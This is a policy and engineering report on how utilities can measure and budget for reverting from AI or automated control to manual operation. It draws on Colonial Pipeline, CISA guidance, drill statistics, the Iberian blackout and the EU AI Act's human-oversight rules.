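Colonial Pipeline, which carries petrol, diesel and jet fuel from the Gulf Coast to New Jersey, had a written obligation to test its preparations for manual operation. Its chief executive, Joseph Blount, told the Senate that an employee found a ransom note on a business computer shortly before 5 a.m. on 7 May 2021, and that staff had shut down all 5,500 miles of pipeline by 6:10. Colonial began restarting the pipeline at about 5 p.m. on 12 May, about 131 hours after the shutdown.

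Colonial's first response was to stop the pipeline, because it feared that the attackers might reach the control system. The controls still worked, but nobody could yet say whether they were safe to use, so the case has more in common with switching off a distrusted AI controller than most forced reversions do. Stopping is often the safest option for a pipeline, but it cuts off the service entirely.

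The Department of Transportation says that the pipeline then moved nearly a million barrels "on a manual basis" within days. Colonial normally carries about 2.5 million barrels a day, or around 13.6 million over 131 hours, so the manual deliveries were about 7% of normal. Colonial ran only parts of the system manually, and only for part of the time, so its manual capacity with a rehearsed plan could have been much higher.

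Under 49 CFR 195.446(c)(3), a pipeline company must "test and verify an internal communication plan to provide adequate means for manual operation" every calendar year, at intervals of no more than 15 months (*Control room management*, in eCFR, the online federal regulations). The company must also test any backup SCADA system just as often and hold joint exercises for controllers and the people they would work with in an emergency.

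In May 2022, the Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration (PHMSA), which enforces the rule, issued a notice alleging five violations and proposing penalties of $986,400. It alleged that Colonial had not prepared and tested such a plan at six locations between Baton Rouge, Louisiana, and Linden, New Jersey. According to the notice, as quoted in Vinson & Elkins' *PHMSA Suggests Operators Should Be Prepared to Operate Sophisticated Pipelines Manually*, the company "was not prepared for manual restart and operation" when the attack came. PHMSA also considered that Colonial had created potential risks to the pipeline itself by improvising a manual restart.

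Colonial replied that the rule covers only communication, so a company has to check that its people can reach one another and know what to say, but doesn't have to be able to run the pipeline by hand. Its briefs quoted PHMSA's *FAQs Control Room Management* (2018), in which the agency accepts a plan for shutting down safely if a company does not intend to operate manually. The law firm Vinson & Elkins made a similar argument and added that manual operation may not be feasible on a sophisticated pipeline.

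Colonial has a reasonable case, since the wording calls for testing a communication plan. PHMSA can respond that the plan is meant to provide adequate means for safe manual operation, and that an untried plan may not do so. The two readings would lead to very different drills. Under Colonial's, a company could comply with a round of phone calls, which would show whether staff can be reached but wouldn't test whether they could keep fuel moving under manual control.

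It is also hard to say how much a tested plan would have shortened the shutdown, because Colonial would still have had to find out how far the attackers had got and check the pipeline before restarting it. But running at even 30% of normal from the second day would have let it deliver about 3.3 million barrels before the restart, instead of nearly one million.

Colonial contested the allegations in the notice, and a proposed penalty is not a finding that a company broke the rule. The proposed penalty was small, at about 8 cents for each of the roughly 12.6 million barrels that didn't move on time. The text of the rule in force in August 2026 lists no amendment since January 2017, so it still doesn't specify whether the yearly test has to involve running anything by hand.

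### CI Fortify and months of isolation

Under newer guidance, operators should be able to keep going for much longer. In May 2026, CISA launched CI Fortify to prepare essential services for cyber-attacks during a war or similar crisis. Cybersecurity Dive reports that CISA wants operators to be able to work safely while isolated "for weeks to months". According to Crowell & Moring's *CISA's CI Fortify Initiative Signals New Expectations for Critical Infrastructure Resilience*, operators should assume that supplier support, remote monitoring, cloud software and business networks may all be unavailable.

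In July, Australia's cyber-security agency, the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), led more detailed guidance, which it published jointly with CISA (2026) and other partners. iTnews' *ASD to critical infrastructure ops* reports that the target is three months of complete disconnection from the internet and all other systems. ASD's earlier *New guidance to help fortify Australia's critical infrastructure* set the same target, and ASD kept it after a 12-month consultation with industry.

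A plant that has cut its outside connections can still run on its own controllers and even its own SCADA, so isolation alone does not put it under manual control. The American Hospital Association's *CISA announces initiative to bolster critical infrastructure against nation-state cyberattacks* (2026) summarises advice that reserves manual operation for cases in which isolation fails and equipment stops working. CISA wants operators to practise switching to manual operation as well as isolation. A utility therefore needs two drills, one that cuts outside connections and one that also removes the automation.

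The isolation drill may reveal more at a utility with AI in its plant. The Australian Signals Directorate's *CI Fortify* (2026) advises operators to record every connection between critical networks and other systems, identify where to cut them, and update the record after any change. An optimiser that runs in a supplier's data centre would stop working once its connection was cut, so the drill would expose an unlisted connection within minutes. WaterISAC's *CISA, Partners Publish OT Isolation Guidance* (2026), a summary for water utilities, also mentions identifying critical customers, and a drill needs a list of them to define its target service.

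Three months of manual work would be beyond many small utilities. The town in the earlier worked example needed two extra people around the clock, which over 13 weeks comes to 4,368 hours, or more than eight people working 40 hours a week without holidays or illness. At $60 an hour, it would cost about $262,000. However well it trained, a department of two would need help from neighbours, contractors or retired operators, and the same crisis might have hit the neighbours too.

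### The large grid exercises

Every two years, NERC runs GridEx, an exercise that simulates an attack on the North American grid. More than 7,000 people from over 500 organisations took part in 2019. NERC's public reports give participation figures and recommend improvements, mostly in communication and coordination, but they don't seem to include times for taking over any control task by hand.

The US defence research agency DARPA ran exercises that were far more realistic than a discussion in a conference room, using real equipment. Its RADICS programme developed tools for restarting a grid within seven days of an attack too severe for utilities to handle alone. Lily Hay Newman described one exercise in *Wired* in November 2018. Utility crews and researchers on Plum Island, off Long Island, had to restart a small grid that, in the scenario, had been without power for weeks, while another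 team played the attackers.

The seven days were a goal, however, and there seems to be no published table of how long crews took for each step, with and without the new tools. The participants also had more experts and equipment close at hand than usual. Both programmes could add a great deal to the evidence by publishing timestamps without names or places, which would reveal little to an attacker.

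### A drill protocol

Until someone publishes such data, a utility has to collect its own. The protocol below uses the six moments of the reversion timeline, from the loss of automation ($t_0$) to its return ($t_5$).

Before the drill, the team writes down the level of service that counts as success, such as normal pressure in every district, and takes a baseline from automated operation during similar hours. If the team chooses the target afterwards, it will be tempted to pick one that the crew met.

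Drills should start without warning where that is safe. Staff can know that a drill will happen this quarter without knowing the day, but a coordinator, a safety observer and anyone who could be harmed by a mistake, such as a hospital, should know exactly when. Live chemical dosing and the balancing of a real grid are unsuitable for surprise drills, so staff should practise those in a simulator. Where a utility can run both announced and unannounced drills, it can compare them to estimate how much surprise slows its own staff, which the pilot experiments don't show.

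To rehearse the withdrawal of an AI controller, the coordinator can show staff plausible but wrong recommendations on a training screen and record when they first object and when someone with authority decides to switch the controller off. This measures the delay between $t_1$ and $t_2$, which incident reports contain little information about. The real controller can keep running the plant during the drill.

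An observer should write down the time of each step as it happens, or take it from phone and control-system logs, because people remember times badly. Besides the six moments, it is useful to record when the crew arrives, first takes a correct reading and first acts correctly. The observer should also note wrong valves, misheard numbers and the hours each person worked.

At least one drill in four could start outside working hours, and in another the manager could ask the person who knows the valves best not to take part. Drills held only on weekday mornings with a full crew don't show how well a utility would return to manual control at night or without key staff.

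The abort rule should be an agreed number that one named person can act on without discussion. For the town with 1,000 cubic metres in its tower, suppose that firefighters need 300 cubic metres in reserve, demand can reach 90 cubic metres an hour, and switching the automation back on takes an hour. Doubling that hour for safety gives an abort level of 300 + 2 × 90, or 480 cubic metres. At the usual demand of 50 cubic metres an hour, a drill that starts with a full tower and no pumping can run for just over ten hours before reaching that level.

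Aborted drills have to stay in the results, because leaving them out understates the average recovery time. If three crews take 50, 60 and 70 minutes and the coordinator stops a fourth at 90, the finished drills average 60 minutes. The average for all four would be more than 67.5, because the fourth crew would have needed more than 90.

A utility should run one drill long enough for people to get tired. An eight-hour drill ends before the first shift change. A three-day drill would include several handovers and bring the same people back for second and third shifts after imperfect sleep. The utility should compare output, errors and response times on the first and last days. If manual capacity falls from 95% to 85%, an estimate of endurance based on the first day is too optimistic.

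**Drills should time the return to automation.** Many controllers add up the gap between a tank's actual and desired level over time and set the valve by the total. A controller that keeps adding while people run the valve can cause trouble when it takes over again. If it adds one percentage point of valve opening for every minute the tank is low, an hour of manual control with the tank low adds 60 points, and the valve will swing open on reconnection. Engineers prevent this by making the controller follow the manual setting until it takes over, and a drill is a good way to check that they have done so.

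An AI controller could first spend a day recommending doses without controlling the valves, while operators compare its doses with their own. The utility should decide beforehand how large a disagreement is acceptable. It should also exclude the drill hours from the data it uses to train models.

### How many drills are enough

A utility that has gone manual ten times without a failure might reasonably feel confident, but ten drills prove less than most people would expect. If the true chance of failure is $p$, the chance of $n$ successes in a row is $(1-p)^n$. The highest failure rate that is still compatible with the results, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

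$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

| Drills without a failure | Highest compatible failure rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

Showing 95% reliability therefore takes 59 drills in a row without a failure. At four drills a year, that takes nearly 15 years, by which time the equipment and most of the crew will have changed. A single failure raises the number to 93. If 59 towns each held one drill and pooled the results, they would learn about the average town but little about a particular one with an old pump and a single operator.

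Recording how long each drill took gives much more information than recording only whether it passed. Suppose ten drills took an average of 60 minutes with a standard deviation of 15, and the buffer time is 120 minutes. If the times follow a normal distribution, standard statistical tables give a multiplier of 2.91 for ten results. The utility can then be 95% confident that at least 95% of reversions under the same conditions would finish within 60 + 2.91 × 15, or about 104 minutes. For 99% of reversions, the multiplier is 3.98 and the limit is just under 120 minutes, which is still within the buffer time. With the same confidence, ten passes alone would show only that at least 74% of reversions would finish in time.

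That result depends heavily on the shape of the distribution, which ten drills are too few to confirm. Task times tend to have a long slow tail, so it would be safer to do the calculation with their logarithms. No calculation covers conditions that the drills left out, so if all ten took place in daylight, the 99% applies only to daylight.

Comparing conditions takes even more drills. With the same standard deviation of 15 minutes, a utility would need about 17 drills by day and 17 by night for an 80% chance of detecting a 15-minute difference. It can learn much of this with less effort by timing the stages separately. If waking people and getting them to the site takes 25 minutes longer at night, a few call-outs will show this without a full drill.

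Practice also changes what a drill measures. If a crew takes 90 minutes the first time and 50 the fourth time, the average of 70 doesn't describe how the crew performed at first or how it performs now. The first result is the best estimate for a crew that has not practised, and the latest is the best estimate for a crew that keeps practising.

### What drills cost and what they miss

A six-hour live drill for eight people takes 48 hours of work, or $2,880 at $60 an hour. Four a year would cost $11,520. Showing 95% reliability would take 59 drills without a failure, which would cost about $170,000. A two-hour discussion among four people costs $480. Drills also displace maintenance and may waste some energy or chemicals. The readiness cost should include all of this.

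The cost of a live drill also includes the risk of an accident. If one drill in 500 led to a boil-water notice that cost the town $200,000, the risk would add $400 to the average cost of a drill. That would be acceptable for a small water system with a full tower. On a transmission grid, one wrong switching order could cost millions, so even a much smaller chance of an error would make a live drill hard to justify.

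Cheaper and safer drills leave more out:

| Type of drill | What it can measure | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Tabletop discussion | Whether people know their roles, who has authority, gaps in the plan | Travel, stiff valves, flat batteries, and nearly all times |
| Simulator | Noticing, deciding and controlling, including dangerous failures | Field crews, real phones, and faults nobody put in the model |
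| Live drill | Travel, access, equipment, manual capacity and fatigue | Severe failures, widespread emergencies, and the fear of real harm |

Tabletop exercises tend to underestimate recovery time because participants assume that every step works. Someone says that a crew has reached the substation, and the discussion moves on. In a live drill, the crew may find that the lock has been changed. Simulators are more convincing than tabletop exercises, but they reproduce only the behaviour their designers understood, so they are a poor way to discover how an unfamiliar AI controller and an old pump will interact.

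A less obvious weakness of live drills is that everyone knows the automation is ready to take over if things go badly, which makes people calmer and perhaps more willing to continue. The coordinator will also have picked a day when the tower is full and the equipment is healthy, so a crew that passes has shown that it can run the plant by hand from a good starting point.

A drill at one utility also doesn't test whether help would be available if several utilities needed it at once. The utility's plan may rely on a contractor who has promised to send two electricians within four hours, and in a drill they will probably come. The July 2026 attacks struck more than 30 Minnesota water systems within about a day, and the same contractor could have made that promise to several of them. A regional exercise could test this cheaply if every utility phoned its contractors in the same hour and counted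 how many people were available.

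## Weighing the cost of manual readiness against the risk of automation

A utility that has measured the time and cost of reverting to manual control can use those figures to decide how much to spend each year on staying ready to revert, and when to switch off a controller that is still running but may be doing something wrong. It can take its time over the spending decision when it sets its budget, but it may have to decide about the controller in the middle of the night, with conflicting evidence and no senior staff awake.

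### When readiness pays for itself

Readiness makes each event cheaper, so it pays if events are frequent enough for the savings to cover the yearly cost:

$$f > \frac{C_{\text{readiness}}}{C_{\text{unready}} - C_{\text{ready}}}$$

In the earlier example of a town water plant, five days of manual operation cost $20,000. If nobody could run the plant by hand, the tower would last 20 hours, and residents would then go without 50 cubic metres an hour for the other 100. At $40 a cubic metre, that lost water is worth $200,000. A boil-water notice could add another $200,000, and emergency contractors and checks $20,000, for a total of $420,000. That is $400,000 more than manual operation. If readiness costs $12,000 a year, it breaks even at 12,000 ÷ 400,000, or 0.03 events a year, so it is worth its cost if the plant loses its automation more than once in 33 years.

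This calculation assumes that the crew always succeeds. Ten drills without a failure are weak evidence of that, because they are compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%. Even at that rate, the average saving would fall only to $296,000, and the break-even frequency would rise only to about once in 25 years.

The town can't rely on its own history to show that events are rarer than the break-even rate of 0.03 a year. Twenty years without an event are compatible with a true rate of up to 0.15 a year, five times the break-even rate. The town would need a century without an event to be 95% sure that the true rate was below 0.03.

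Spending on readiness can also be worthwhile overall even if some of the individual purchases aren't. Suppose another $5,000 a year for training would raise the crew's chance of success from 90% to 95%. That would save an average of $20,000 per event (5% of $400,000), so the training pays for itself only if events happen more than once every four years. Labelled valves and a written checklist cost much less and would probably pay for themselves almost anywhere.

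### When to switch off a suspect controller

If a controller might be misbehaving, the utility should switch it off when the expected harm from leaving it on is greater than the cost of reverting plus the expected harm from mistakes people make while running the plant:

$$pH > C_{\text{rev}} + M$$

$H$ is the size of the harm, and $p$ is the chance that the controller causes it before staff would otherwise have settled the question. If reverting costs $20,000, manual errors add $10,000 on average, and the harm would be $2 million, the threshold for $p$ is 30,000 ÷ 2,000,000, or 1.5%. The utility should therefore revert even if it is 98% sure no harm would follow, because the remaining 2% chance is above the threshold.

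| Case | Chance of harm at which to revert |
|---|---|
| Original figures | 1.5% |
| The harm would be $10 million | 0.3% |
| Expected harm from manual errors is $50,000 | 3.5% |
| Reverting prevents only half of the harm | 3% |
| The town is unprepared, so reverting costs $420,000 | 21.5% |

The last row shows why a town with a high reversion cost might keep running automation it doubts. On these figures, an unprepared town facing a 10% chance of a $2 million accident would be right to leave the controller on and accept an expected loss of $200,000. A prepared town would switch it off at a cost of $30,000. Preparation is therefore worth $170,000 each time the town has such a doubt, even if the controller turns out to be fine.

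The break-even calculation for readiness left out this benefit. If doubts like this arise once in 20 years, the benefit is worth $8,500 a year. Forced events that happen only once a century add $4,000 a year, so readiness that costs $12,000 a year would still be just worth the money.

Incentives can push operators further towards leaving the controller on. A supervisor who reverts needlessly will have to explain a $20,000 bill, whereas one who wrongly leaves the controller on will usually face no consequences. Writing the threshold down in advance would help, because the supervisor could then cite a rule to justify reverting.

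### False alarms, delay and guesswork

The chance of harm is hard to judge because most alarms about a normally reliable controller are false. Suppose a controller misbehaves on one day in 1,000, and a monitor detects 95% of those days but raises a false alarm on 1% of good days. Over 100,000 days, it would raise 95 true alarms and 999 false ones, so only 8.7% of alarms would be real. If a misbehaving controller causes the $2 million harm one time in five, the chance of harm after an alarm is 1.7%, just above the 1.5% threshold. With twice as many false alarms, the chance would fall to 0.9%, and the utility should leave the controller on.

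CISA advises operators to understand how an AI system's false positives compare with the base rate of true positives. It also warns that alarm errors can cause unnecessary downtime and distract staff. In this example, reverting to manual control after every alarm would mean four reversions a year and cost about $120,000 in total.

A cheap independent check helps much more than a slightly better monitor. Suppose an operator tests a water sample by hand after each alarm, and the test catches 90% of real faults and wrongly reports a fault in 5% of the other cases. After a bad result, the chance that the controller is at fault rises from 8.7% to 63%, and the chance of harm rises to 13%, well above the threshold. After a good result, the chance of harm is only 0.2%, well below the threshold.

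However, the controller may do damage while the utility investigates. Suppose there is a 10% chance that it is faulty, and that a faulty controller has a 2% chance of causing the $2 million harm in any given hour. Each hour of waiting then has an expected cost of 0.10 × 0.02 × $2 million, or $4,000. An investigation that settles the question has a 90% chance of avoiding a $30,000 reversion, for an expected saving of $27,000. That saving exceeds the expected cost of waiting if the investigation takes less than about 6 hours 45 minutes. If a faulty controller were ten times as likely to cause the harm in an hour, the limit would be about 40 minutes.

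Staff will rarely know these probabilities. A single decision like this one depends on the average of the plausible values. If one engineer puts the chance of harm at 0.1% and an equally credible colleague puts it at 5%, the average is 2.55%, so the utility should revert. People often settle near the geometric mean instead, about 0.7% here, which would lead to the opposite decision. Uncertainty about a small probability therefore tends to favour reverting, or at least running another test.

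Some planners use methods that avoid probabilities, such as least worst regret, which picks the option that would leave the decision-maker least sorry in the worst case. A needless reversion costs $30,000, while failing to revert before an accident costs almost $2 million more than reverting would have, so this rule always favours reverting. A utility that followed it would switch off its controller whenever it heard a rumour of trouble. Britain's grid operator NESO applies the method to a set of scenarios when it recommends how much generating capacity to buy. Panel of Technical Experts (2026), a review of that work for the government, supports NESO's decision to adjust the result by judgement, adding an ad hoc risk premium.

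### Putting a price on lost service

Electricity regulators publish estimates of what a unit of lost service is worth to customers, which is $v$ in the event-cost formula. They call it the *value of lost load* or, in Australia, the *value of customer reliability* (VCR). The Australian Energy Regulator's *2025 Residential VCR segments* (2025) gives household values from A$25.81 to A$57.20 per kilowatt-hour, depending on the area. An hour-long outage would therefore cost 10,000 homes a total of between A$258,100 and A$572,000 if each would have used one kilowatt-hour.

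Network companies required to use these values should have adopted the latest ones from 18 December 2025, according to the AER's *Values of Customer Reliability 2025 Annual Adjustment* (2025). That update only adjusted the values for inflation, but customers' own answers can change them much more. The value customers reported placing on reliability had fallen by an average of 18%, according to *Reliability Panel seeks views on draft reliability standard and settings* from the AEMC, the commission that makes Australia's electricity market rules.

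A reliability standard sets how much lost supply is acceptable, based on such values. More generating capacity means fewer outages but higher bills, and the efficient level is where the last dollar spent on capacity avoids a dollar's worth of outages. In April 2026, the AEMC Reliability Panel's *2026 Reliability Standard and Settings Review* recommended raising the permitted shortfall from 0.002% of demand to 0.003%, or from about 10 minutes a year to 16, starting in July 2028. The panel compares this to lengthening a once-in-ten-years rotating blackout for around half the population from three hours to five. Two of its reasons were the higher cost of new power stations and the lower value of reliability.

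Utilities can judge manual readiness by the same standard. If preparing for manual dispatch costs A$100,000 a year and prevents the loss of 2,500 kilowatt-hours of supply in an average year, each kilowatt-hour saved costs A$40. That would be worth paying where customers value a kilowatt-hour at A$57.20, but not where they value it at A$25.81.

These values fit control failures imperfectly. The Australian standard covers shortages of generation, while the AEMC Reliability Panel estimates that over 99% of the outages customers experience come from local networks. An average over a whole region can also hide a severe loss in one place. Load shedding cut power to customers in northern New South Wales in July 2024, but the region still met the standard that year, according to AEMC's *The National Electricity Market Reliability & Security Report FY2025* (2026). The value placed on a one-hour outage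 at home is also a poor guide to the harm of a third day without power, when food has spoiled and phones are dead. A utility planning for long reversions should use a higher value for the later hours.

### Rare and severe harm

A one-in-a-million chance of losing $2 billion and a one-in-1,000 chance of losing $2 million have the same expected cost, $2,000. Many people would pay more to avoid the $2 billion loss, especially if it meant deaths or the end of a town.

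The NRC mostly uses expected values. Its analysts multiply the reduction in accident frequency by the consequences of an accident, assign a dollar value to radiation doses, and discount later benefits. If a change lowered the yearly chance of a $10 billion accident by one in 100,000, its benefit would be $100,000 a year. Over 20 years, that is worth about $1.5 million today at a discount rate of 3%, or $1.1 million at 7%. However, the NRC can order a change regardless of cost if a plant needs it for *adequate protection* of the public.

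The NRC's study of automating more operator actions shows how uncertain cost-benefit estimates can be. The estimated cost of $9,200 per person-rem averted was well above the $2,000 at which the NRC valued a person-rem in 2000, and is still above the $5,200 it has used since, so the change isn't worth its cost at either value. But the staff's estimate could be off by a factor of 10 or more, which would be enough to reverse the result.

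British safety law gives more weight to preventing harm than to saving money. Employers have to reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable", which engineers usually call "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. Since a 1949 court case about a coal mine, this has meant taking a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. The law sets no fixed ratio of cost to risk removed, but the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, has suggested factors from about 2 for low risks to the public up to 10 for high ones. Some risks are too high to accept, almost regardless of what it would cost to reduce them.

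A factor of three seems to cut the switch-off threshold from 1.5% to 0.5%. But the harm from manual errors is also a safety risk and should count three times as well:

$$3pH > C_{\text{rev}} + 3M$$

The threshold is then (20,000 + 30,000) ÷ 6,000,000, or 0.83%. A factor of ten lowers it to 0.6%, but no factor can bring it below 0.5%, because at 0.5% running the plant by hand is as dangerous as leaving the controller on. Caution about AI therefore justifies reverting at the slightest doubt only if the people taking over are very reliable.

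### Who pays and who benefits

The utility pays for readiness, but its customers bear most of the loss if it isn't ready. Suppose repairs, lost sales and claims cost the unprepared town's water company only $60,000 of the $420,000 total. Readiness then saves the company $40,000 per event instead of $400,000, so an event would have to occur about once every three years, rather than once every 33, for the company to break even. A company that considered only its own costs would not prepare. NATS was in a similar position after its flight-planning failure in 2023.

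Automation can widen this gap, because the company keeps the savings on chemicals and labour while its customers bear the risk. An honest business case for an AI controller would subtract from these savings the cost of staying ready to run without it. In a town of Braham's size, $12,000 a year would come to about $7 per resident, which customers might agree to pay if asked.

A regulator can close the gap by requiring readiness, by letting the company recover the cost through its charges, or by making it pay for lost service. Britain's Interruptions Incentive Scheme takes the last approach, rewarding or penalising local electricity networks according to their outages. A report published by National Grid, which owns some of those networks, suggests improving the scheme and letting the value of lost load vary between types of customer, so that an outage would count differently for a dialysis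 patient than for an empty holiday home.

Customers can also end up paying too much for reliability. JEC's *Submission to AEMC 2026 Reliability Standard and Settings Review* (2025), from an Australian consumer group, argues that for years the cost of avoiding outages has hurt consumers far more than the outages have. This is a fair objection to keeping a full manual crew on call at every utility, but a weaker one to cheap measures such as drills. The group was also writing about power supply in general rather than control failures.

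### Failures that hit many utilities at once

Sharing a crew between towns appears to save money. Suppose 30 towns share a contractor who can run three plants at a time, and each town needs the contractor for one five-day event every ten years. If the events are independent, the chance that more than three towns need the contractor on a given day is less than one in a million.

An attack like the one in Minnesota in July 2026 makes that calculation useless, because it can hit all 30 towns on the same day. Only one town in ten would then get help. If one in five of a town's events is of this kind, its average cost per event is

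$$0.8 \times 20{,}000 + 0.2 \times (0.1 \times 20{,}000 + 0.9 \times 420{,}000) = \$92{,}000$$

instead of $20,000. If a crew of its own costs the town $8,000 a year more than sharing, it saves $72,000 per event and pays if events come more often than once in nine years. The town expects one every ten, so sharing is still slightly cheaper.

However, the $420,000 estimate assumes that neighbouring towns still have water. In a regional emergency, tankers, bottled water and spare parts run short at the same time. If the loss rose to $600,000, the break-even frequency would fall to once in 13 years, and the town should have its own crew.

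AI could make simultaneous failures more common if many plants use the same model. A faulty update would reach all of them within days, and an input that causes errors in one controller would cause errors in the others. Utilities could reduce this risk by updating a few plants first and waiting before updating the rest. Utilities in a region could also agree beforehand which plants get the shared crew first, since otherwise it will probably go to the first plant that calls.

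### When people are too slow

All of this assumes that people can run the processes by hand. Critics of manual fallback can argue that some processes move too fast for that, so money spent on crews and drills for them is wasted, and may even do harm if it gives a utility false confidence. The blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 is good evidence for this view.

The problem was high voltage. To keep voltage steady, a grid must balance reactive power, which flows back and forth between equipment and the grid without doing useful work. Lightly loaded lines produce reactive power, and a surplus pushes the voltage up. Generators can absorb the surplus, as can shunt reactors, which are large coils that operators connect to the grid. *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (Gouverneur, 2025) lists shunt reactors among the manual controls, along with switching lines and adjusting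 transformers. Generators and some electronic equipment respond automatically.

Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* describes the sequence in the final European investigation, which a panel of 49 experts from grid companies and regulators published in March 2026:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03 to 12:22 | Power swings back and forth across the grid in two episodes, and operators damp the swings |
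| 12:32:00 | Voltage begins to rise at many points in Spain |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips and disconnects 355 megawatts of generation |
| 12:33:16 | Another 727 megawatts disconnect near Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Another 928 megawatts disconnect in several regions |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:24 | The last link to France stops carrying power |

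Each generator that disconnected had been absorbing reactive power, so its loss raised the voltage further and tripped the next one. At 12:32, Spain was using about 58% of its shunt reactor capacity, according to *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a presentation by ENTSO-E, the European association of grid operators. Operators had disconnected some reactors minutes earlier, when the swings lowered the voltage, and had no time to reconnect them by hand.

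Operators had 57 seconds between the start of the rise and the first trip. If deciding and switching takes three minutes, what the nuclear industry calls the time margin is minus 123 seconds. Even a crew twice as fast would have been more than half a minute late. Training can't fix that, and the panel recommended controlling the reactors automatically.

Automation also fell short in this case. Automatic load shedding worked as designed but did not stop the collapse, because its designers had mainly planned for a shortage of generation. Many wind and solar plants ran in a mode that tied their reactive power to their output, so when their output fell they absorbed less reactive power, just as the grid needed them to absorb more. *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026), by the British energy research centre UKERC, notes that the pre-defined actions operators took to counter the swings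 made the high voltage worse. The Spanish operator had already identified the gap in the rules for renewable generators and was waiting for its regulator to approve a change.

People also had more than the final 90 seconds to act. Voltage had been varying noticeably since about 10:30. A power station in Andalusia was out of service, and Gouverneur records that the Spanish operator decided that morning that no replacement was needed for the rest of the day. The panel's simulations indicate that a larger reserve of reactive power could have prevented the cascade, and operators could have arranged that reserve hours ahead.

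Restoring the grid was also slow human work. Portugal's network was fully back at 00:22 and Spain's at about 04:00. Several attempts to restart parts of Spain using power stations in those areas had failed, and voice links at local networks and power stations also broke down. The panel wants key organisations to be able to communicate for at least 24 hours without public networks, and to train together for restoration at least every three years.

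Spanish operators had always switched the reactors by hand, so the blackout is evidence about the speed of manual control, not about returning to it. It supports the objection for emergency voltage control, protective relays and governors, but not for planning a day's generation, restarting a grid or running a water plant, where people have hours to act.

### Fallbacks that don't need a crew

A utility that wants to stop using a suspect AI controller has other choices besides manual control.

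| Fallback | Main cost | When it works badly |
|---|---|---|
| Simpler automation with fixed rules | Some lost efficiency | Its settings are out of date, or it uses the same faulty sensor |
| Local automatic control at each site | Less coordination between sites | One site has to react quickly to another |
| Safe shutdown | The whole service, once any stored supply runs out | Stopping is itself dangerous |
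| Manual control | Labour, and often lower capacity | The process is faster than people, or too few people are available |

Simpler automation is usually the best first choice for replacing an AI controller. For example, a conventional dosing controller can add chlorine in proportion to flow and correct the dose using a separate sensor. If switching to it costs $2,000 and adds $1,000 of expected harm, the threshold in the town's example falls from 1.5% to 0.15%. The utility can then act on a suspicion one-tenth as strong, which is a big advantage when early signs are ambiguous. Conventional automation can also act within a second, which removes most of the objection about speed.

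A utility could check the simpler controller's settings by running the plant on it for about an hour each month. That controller should also have its own sensors where possible. An attack on the control network may disable both controllers at once, so some ability to work by hand remains useful even at a highly automated plant.

Local control works well when central control fails. A pumping station that keeps its tank between two levels can run for days without outside instructions. But it can't detect a burst main across town, so someone still has to watch the whole system.

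Shutdown is underrated for processes with a large buffer. The town could stop its plant as soon as it doubted the chlorine dosing and supply customers from the tower. With 300 cubic metres reserved for firefighters, a full tower would last 14 hours at normal demand. If a crew needs three hours to start manual operation, staff have 11 hours to investigate before the crew must begin, and the suspect controller can do no further harm in that time. Stopping is far more costly for a pipeline that supplies a whole region, as Colonial found, and dangerous for a sewage station that would flood homes. A grid operator has no real equivalent, since the closest option is disconnecting customers.

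Utilities can combine these fallbacks. A water plant could switch from its AI controller to fixed rules, then shut down while the water tower supplies customers, and call in a crew only if neither step solves the problem. The utility would then need the expensive crew less often.

### What official texts require

In December 2025, CISA and Australian and other agencies published joint guidance on AI in operational technology. They advise utilities to ask first whether an established technology would meet their needs. Utilities that do use AI need the failsafe and thresholds mentioned earlier, and incident plans that include how to bypass or replace the AI. The agencies also say that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings.

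The guidance doesn't recommend measuring how long reverting to manual control takes or what it costs. Its sample business case, for an AI system that predicts generator failures, sets targets of 25% less downtime and 15% lower maintenance costs, but none for working without the system. The guidance is also voluntary. It does recommend performance indicators for AI, and a utility could easily make reversion time one of them.

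The EU's AI Act will be binding, and its list of high-risk uses, in Annex III, includes AI used as a safety component in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. An AI that doses chlorine probably qualifies, because its failure could endanger health. One that only picks the cheapest hour to pump might not, so some of the automation discussed here could fall outside the Act's duties for high-risk uses.

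Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, resist relying on it too much, override its output and stop it in a safe state. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. If the organisation has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must suspend use and inform the supplier and the authorities.

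These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus moved the date for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027, according to the law firm Orrick's summary, *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Systems already on the market by then generally come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards, so a controller that a utility installs in 2026 could stay outside the rules for years.

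Neither article sets a maximum reversion time or requires anyone to measure the time or the cost. A water company could comply by having a stop button, a trained operator and a plant that shuts down safely, and still not know how long its customers would be without water. The duty to suspend a risky system makes this omission more serious, because a company that can't run its plant any other way would have to choose between breaking the law and cutting off the supply.
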